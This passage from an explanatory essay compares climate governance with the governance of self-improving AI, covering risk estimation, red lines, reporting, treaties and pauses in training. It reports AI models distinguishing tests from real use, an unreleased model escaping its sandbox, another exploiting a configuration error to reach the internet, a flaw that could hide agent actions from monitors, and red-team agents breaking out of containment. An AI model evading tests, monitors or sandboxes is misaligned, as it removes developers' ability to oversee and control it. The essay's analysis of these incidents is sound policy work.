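Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to prevent both complacency and panic. A vivid story can make a remote disaster seem likely, but underwriters can give it a probability close to zero. Carpenter and colleagues warn that one inflated estimate could still lead a regulator to ban a useful system, especially early on, when there are few other estimates to balance it. They also warn against adopting the strictest possible rule because of the worst story anyone can imagine.

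The mathematical case for the method is weaker than it looks. Carpenter and colleagues assume that analysts without scenarios miss part of what the scenario writers see, and that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. Under those assumptions, scenarios are almost bound to improve the estimates. But if underwriters consistently overestimated unfamiliar dangers, more scenarios could make the total estimate less accurate. There is no real disaster to check the estimates against.

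The model also assumes that disasters are independent, and a meta-risk makes that assumption false. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that one attack may lead to others and that damage to a power grid can spread to transport and finance. They think the model can be extended to cover these effects. For meta-risks, scenarios are probably better used to study those links directly. A scenario in which an AI-assisted cyberattack disables hospitals during an epidemic gives experts something specific to estimate and helps them see where someone could have stopped the chain of events.

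Publishing the stories is risky because attackers can read them too. Carpenter and colleagues add that an AI system working against its makers might choose a kind of harm nobody had written about, so some scenarios may need to stay private.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to judge. If policymakers act too early, they may lock in measures that do not work. If they wait for conclusive data, people may suffer serious harm. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the report, which makes no policy recommendations.

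Testing does not fully resolve the dilemma. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous ability before release. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons.

Those companies acted before they had proof. The later Boston laboratory trial with beginners was inconclusive, but the safeguards were still a reasonable precaution, since a company can loosen them when it has better evidence. A permanent ban on AI in biology would have been much harder to justify on the same evidence, because it would also have stopped useful research.

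The consequences of waiting differ greatly between the two meta-risks. During a year of further climate research, the planet would warm by about 0.03°C at the present rate. Bengio and colleagues think that by 2030 AI progress could slow down, continue as before or, if AI speeds up its own research, accelerate dramatically. If it accelerates, a year spent gathering evidence could leave regulators with data about systems that are several generations old. Regulators could save time by deciding in advance which findings would lead to which measures, though they would still have to choose those findings under uncertainty.

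### Which rule to use

The choice depends on what people do not know.

| Kind of ignorance | Suitable approach | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People have rough probabilities, and the possible losses are limited | Expected value | Flood defences in a town with long storm records |
| A disaster looks almost impossible, but the argument may be flawed | Independent checks of the argument | A Venus-like runaway greenhouse |
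| A catastrophe has a credible mechanism but no reliable probability, and preventing it creates no comparable danger | Precaution limited to catastrophes | Protecting the most capable AI models from theft |
| Experts disagree about the model, and every option could end badly | Robust decision making | How fast to automate AI research |
| A step cannot be undone, and useful information is likely to arrive in time | Keeping options open | Publishing a model's weights |
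| People cannot list what might go wrong | Structured scenarios, followed by one of the other approaches | How self-improving AI might affect relations between nuclear powers |

A single decision may need several of these approaches. A government considering whether to let companies automate AI research could require protection against theft straight away while it commissions scenarios, then test different speed limits across many possible futures. If it later had to decide whether to approve an irreversible release, it could ask what another six months of testing would be likely to reveal.

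## Governing a meta-risk

Whichever approach a government chooses, it needs to monitor the danger, set limits, get countries and companies to keep to them, be able to stop the dangerous activity, and put someone in charge of effects that spread from one field to another. Governments have been trying to do this for the climate since the early 1990s but have only just begun for advanced AI.

### Measuring the danger

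The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reviews published studies but does no research of its own. Its scientists write the assessment, and governments then approve the summary line by line. A full assessment takes five to seven years, but a government that has approved the wording finds it harder to dispute the findings later. Scientists can also measure carbon dioxide in the atmosphere without relying on polluters. They have done so on Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958, and anyone with the right instrument can check the figure.

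Temperature and CO2 records show little sign of an approaching tipping point, so researchers look for a warning signal called critical slowing down. A forest recovers from a drought and an ocean current from a wet year, but each recovers more slowly as it nears its threshold. In the simple tipping equation described earlier, an element with a threshold of 4°C takes 1.5 times as long to recover at 2°C of warming as with no warming, 2.2 times as long at 3°C and 7.5 times as long at 3.9°C. Most of the slowing therefore comes late, and the early part is easy to confuse with ordinary variation or the effect of a change of instruments.

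In 2022 Chris Boulton and colleagues found from satellite data that more than three-quarters of the Amazon had been losing resilience in this way since the early 2000s. A year later, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used sea temperatures to estimate that the Atlantic overturning circulation would collapse around the middle of the century, with a range from 2025 to 2095. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues then made similar calculations with other data sets and assumptions, and got dates from 2050 to 8065. The signals can help show which systems are weakening, but the dates are too uncertain to plan around.

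AI has no equivalent of the carbon dioxide record from Mauna Loa. The best figures on how much AI research AI does come from AI companies' assessments of themselves. Field and colleagues asked their interviewees what evidence would change their minds about automated research. Coding ability came up most often, in eight interviews, followed by demonstrations such as a new algorithm or a model that trains another model without help. Some wanted to track how long a task AI can complete alone, and one thought that perhaps five more doublings would bring it to 40 hours. METR, which makes these measurements, said in May 2026 that its tasks could not give reliable results above 16 hours, so they could not show whether AI had reached 40.

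Two interviewees suggested watching for companies that start keeping their best models to themselves. This would be a telling sign, but it would also hide most other signs from outsiders.

Outsiders have few rights to check AI companies' safety practices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria. No company scored above 25 percent on letting outsiders help design its tests, and all 12 scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside testers write.

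The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 shows the danger of relying on the responsible company for data. Stauffer and colleagues cite it as an example of poorly handled uncertainty because early underestimates of the leak complicated the response. The first public estimates were 1,000 to 5,000 barrels a day, but government scientists later put the flow at more than 50,000.

Outsiders have found weaknesses when given access to AI companies' systems. In a 2026 pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, found several, including one that AI agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

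### Limits and the specification problem

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments set out to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. People can convert these temperature limits into a limit on emissions, which they can control. On the IPCC's central estimate, every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 adds about 0.45°C. Warming is now about 1.4°C, so the world can emit roughly 220 billion tonnes more before reaching 1.5°C. At the current rate of about 40 billion tonnes a year, that would take five or six years, even before counting other greenhouse gases.

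The conversion works because warming rises almost in proportion to total emissions, and a tonne of CO2 emitted in 2040 will add about as much warming as a tonne emitted today. There is also no dispute about what counts as a tonne. Even so, the limit has not held. It applies to all countries collectively, and no country has an agreed share of it.

AI companies have also set their own limits. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 had two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reached the lower threshold, "High", if it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach the upper threshold, "Critical", was to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. This test is fairly concrete, but OpenAI could confirm the result only after months of rapid progress.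 If it had to observe the pace for three months, it would already have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate.

A forecasting researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues thought any threshold would have a problem: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. The interviewers call this the specification problem.

A group of scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 proposed a red line that "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". The rule covers roughly what people fear, but it is vague and hard to apply. Programmers have long used software that automatically makes other software run faster, and one interviewee pointed out that this blurs the definition of self-improvement. "Human approval" is just as vague, so a company could automate nearly all its research, have an employee click "approve" once a week,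 and claim to comply.

Suppose regulators replace this with a score of 90 percent on a fixed set of research tasks. An inspector could then check compliance in a day, but the score would not reliably measure danger. A company could train a harmless model on similar tasks until it scored 90 percent, while a model that scored 85 percent might be dangerous when 10,000 copies worked together.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model can pose a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed, then in three years a developer could use a 27th of the calculations, or about 4 × 10^23, to build a model as capable as one trained at the threshold today. The European Commission can change the threshold or designate models below it, but both require the judgement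 that a fixed number was supposed to avoid.

### The case against strict limits

Field and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about whether red lines for AI research were a good idea. Several worried that a limit set too early could block useful work and that one set too late would do nothing. A researcher at a leading company thought AI might cross any threshold chosen today without much happening, which would make the threshold look "pretty silly". Others doubted that anyone could enforce a limit. One predicted that getting companies to prove they were complying would be "a nightmare", and some thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or surveillance that nobody could justify.

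These are serious objections, but a former researcher at one of the companies gave the best reason for having fixed rules anyway, calling a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule makes no allowance for circumstances, so a company that has just spent billions of dollars on a model and wants to release it can't argue for an exception.

The companies' policies leave plenty of room for that. Stelling and colleagues found that the policies qualified major steps, like pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who had the final say. Every company scored below 25 percent for stating how much risk it would accept. Overall scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

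The scores measure what companies have written, so a careful company whose written policy lacks detail would score poorly. The criteria come partly from aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, so the low scores are not just a result of impossible standards.

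Much of the dispute depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. Suppose only one in ten models that cross it is dangerous. A ban would block nine useful models for every dangerous one, while a review by outsiders might delay those nine by six weeks. A badly placed threshold is therefore much easier to tolerate if it triggers a review, provided the reviewers can still block the dangerous model.

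### Reporting instead of red lines

Almost all interviewees favoured some form of transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds. They most often suggested making companies report how far they had automated AI research, giving outsiders a better view of models used internally, and keeping meaningful human oversight.

A reporting rule has the great advantage that it works even if nobody knows where the danger begins. It would also supply some of the numbers missing from the debate over runaway self-improvement, such as how much of a company's research budget goes to AI labour. If the rule proves unnecessary, companies will have lost some staff time and perhaps a little secrecy.

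How often companies report would matter a great deal. By Anthropic's own rating, the share of its research that AI led rose from 1 to 26 percent in about half a year. A regulator that received one report every January would have learned of this only months later. Companies would also need to count in the same way, or each would choose the method that suited it.

Climate policy shows the main weakness of reporting. Industrialised countries have reported their greenhouse gas emissions to the United Nations since the 1990s, but global emissions kept rising. The reports made it possible to see who was failing, but they did not compel anyone to act. For AI, it would make sense to require frequent reports and to agree in advance that certain figures would trigger an outside review.

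### Binding countries

Nearly every country joined the UN climate convention of 1992. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries accepted binding emissions targets. The United States never ratified the protocol. Canada, which was on course to miss its target, announced in 2011 that it was leaving and faced no penalty.

Governments concluded that countries would not accept targets imposed from outside, so under the Paris Agreement each country chooses its own. It must submit a plan every five years and report on progress, but it has no legal duty to meet its target. The UN Environment Programme says that in 2015 the world was heading for 3 to 3.5°C of warming this century. Ripple and colleagues now expect about 2.8°C. Some of the improvement comes from cheap solar power, which countries might have adopted without a treaty. The agreement also could not keep the United States, which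 left for the second time in January 2026.

The latest annual conference, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026 without an overall agreement. This was the first such failure since Copenhagen in 2009, according to volny.centrum.cz's *Klimatická konference COP31 ztroskotala. Shodu ve třech oblastech ale přece jen přinesla*. Delegates negotiated for almost 50 hours past the deadline, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). The final draft accepted that warming would exceed 1.5°C and called for keeping the overshoot small and short, but did not mention fossil fuels.

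People disagree about who was to blame for COP31 ending without a major deal. The European Union said it could not endorse a text that left out fossil fuels and emphasised carbon capture so heavily, as though it could replace cutting emissions (Down To Earth, *COP31 ends with no major deal*). Sources in the Turkish presidency said that Saudi Arabia accepted a reference to fossil fuels, but the EU then objected to passages on trade (Hürriyet Daily News, *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*). The Centre for Science and Environment, a think tank in Delhi, blamed rich countries for holding up progress on finance.

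All three have an interest in their own version, but nobody disputes that the conference decides by consensus, so a few determined governments can stop the rest. Consensus protects small countries from having rules forced on them, but it also gives oil-exporting countries a say over any wording about oil.

The conference did settle many smaller matters. The presidency reported agreement on 36 agenda items, and Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* reports 46 decisions under the convention and its two treaties. Countries ended a long argument over who runs the Adaptation Fund, which helps poorer countries prepare for a hotter climate. They then pledged it about $50 million, or 4 percent of its target of at least $1.2 billion for 2026–2029, according to Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026).

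Climate finance also has a specification problem. In 2025 governments promised to triple the money for adaptation by 2035, but in Antalya they could not agree on a starting figure. The target would be $60 billion if the baseline were $20 billion, and $120 billion if it were $40 billion. Leaving out the baseline made the promise easier to sign, but now no one can tell whether countries are keeping it.

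Smaller groups of countries can move faster. About 80 countries backed a Turkish plan to raise electricity's share of the world's final energy use to 35 percent by 2035, but a voluntary pledge attracts the countries that were already willing.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has worked better than any climate treaty. Its members restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave countries a reason to join. A handful of companies made most of the chemicals, and they were developing substitutes. Advanced AI is similar in that only a few companies can train the best models, and they depend on a few makers of advanced chips. But nobody has a substitute to sell, so a company that stopped automating its research would give up what its investors are paying for.

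### Binding companies

The AI Act defines "systemic risk" more narrowly than is usual in this subject. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. It must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on the models.

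By this definition, a chain of bank failures is not a systemic risk unless an AI model of this kind causes it. Self-improving AI fits better, since the Act's preamble mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. But the definition concerns the harm a model could do, and a company could assess that fully without considering whether faster AI progress makes war between other countries more likely.

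The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, or take a model off the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The powers are only a few months old, so it is too early to judge them. It is also unclear how far the rules apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research, where a runaway process would probably begin.

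California's SB 53 addresses that gap directly. As Stelling and colleagues explain, it requires large developers to publish safety policies that also cover internal use. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own policy, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. This gives companies a reason to promise less, since a policy with fewer commitments is harder to violate. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers the largest developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

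The newest national commitments in the US are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for AI risks. These are sensible measures, since seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues examined had scored zero on internal audit, and nine had scored 10 percent or less on oversight by a board committee. But no court can enforce the accord, and a company can replace an auditor it finds inconvenient.

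### Being able to stop

Nobody can stop climate change quickly. In 2020, lockdowns cut global CO2 emissions by about 5 percent, with no noticeable effect on temperature, because warming depends on all the CO2 people have ever emitted. By contrast, a company can stop training an AI model in an afternoon, and OpenAI did this twice in 2026.

In August, OpenAI paused part of its most advanced training for two weeks and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models.

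During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents succeeded, finding unknown flaws in widely used software, moving between systems and reaching the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said no escape route was both trivially easy and hidden from its monitors. It fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

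The pauses show that a leading company can stop, learn something useful and start again without losing too much progress. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, 11 days of lost progress amounts to an efficiency gain of about 3 percent. But an accident set off each pause. OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to resume, and it announced the restart three weeks later. METR and Redwood had not verified its fixes to the weaknesses they had found.

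Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. When the company rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped this pledge and said it would not pause if it had no significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that companies which measure their risk against their rivals' could all lower their standards together. If every company adopted Anthropic's rule, none would pause in a close race, because none would have a significant lead.

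There is a reasonable argument behind the change. Suppose a careful company has a 70 percent chance of reaching self-improving AI before its careless rival. The risk of catastrophe is 5 percent if the careful company gets there first and 15 percent if the rival does, so the total risk is 8 percent. If only the careful company pauses, the risk from its own AI falls to 3 percent, but its chance of being first falls to 40 percent, and the total risk rises to 10.2 percent. If both pause, the careful company's chance of being first stays at 70 percent, the two risks fall to 3 and 9 percent, and the total falls to 4.8 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company could sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down first.

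Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar proposal in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Coordination on pace is harder, partly because competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back a product.

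Biologists have jointly paused research before. In 2011, two groups made strains of H5N1 bird flu that spread more easily between mammals. Stauffer and colleagues cite this as a case of research advancing faster than the rules. In January 2012, leading flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, and the pause ended up lasting a year. They were a small community that depended on public funding, and none of them risked losing a market worth billions.

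Countries have cautiously begun to cooperate. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He added that they should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

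Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), on the financial news site BigGo Finance, reports that the two leaders also agreed on minimum guardrails, but this should be treated with caution until either government confirms it. Three days before the meeting, the US had tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, and China objected.

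An incident channel between governments could prevent a disaster without slowing AI research. If an AI agent that escaped from an American laboratory attacked a Chinese power station, Beijing might mistake the attack for an act of war, and a phone call within the hour could matter more than any treaty on the pace of research. The channel makes AI accidents less likely to lead to war, even if the number of accidents stays the same.

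### Putting someone in charge of the links

Most governments have separate ministries for health, energy and defence, but none for problems that spread from one area to another. Suppose an offline backup system for hospitals, power grids, ports and banks would cost $10 million and save each of the four responsible ministries $4 million in expected losses. No ministry would buy it alone, because it would spend $10 million to save $4 million, even though the government as a whole would save $16 million.

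Stauffer and colleagues recommend that the central parts of government deal with global catastrophic risks, instead of adding them to the work of disaster agencies. They want the responsible bodies to analyse and plan together, and to test their plans regularly. They also suggest looking for "circuit-breaker" actions that slow or stop a growing disaster. They give no worked examples, but the chains of events described earlier suggest some. Grain exporters could agree in advance not to ban sales during a shortage, and hospitals could practise working without computers.

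Britain made one "lead government department" responsible for planning for each major risk, so the health department led on pandemics. The official Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in July 2024 that this did not work for emergencies that affect the whole of society. The health department could prepare hospitals, but it had no authority over schools, borders or the economy. The Inquiry recommended abolishing the system for such emergencies and putting the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister, in charge of them. It also told the government to stop relying on a single worst-case scenario for each risk, since planners had prepared mainly for influenza.

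A central office can fail too. The people closest to a prime minister spend most of their time on the current crisis, and the specialists who understand viruses or power grids work elsewhere. Without money or authority, the office would mostly write reports. It would probably work best with a small permanent staff, experts on loan from the ministries, and a budget for worthwhile things that no single ministry will pay for, such as the backup system.

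The same gap exists between countries, and it is harder to fill. Stauffer and colleagues point out that no single institution has the legitimacy to act alone on a global scale, and that some countries are much less able to govern risks than others. They recommend helping the weaker countries improve. A new disease or a failed harvest may appear first in a poor country, so paying for its inspectors could be one of the cheaper ways for rich countries to protect themselves.
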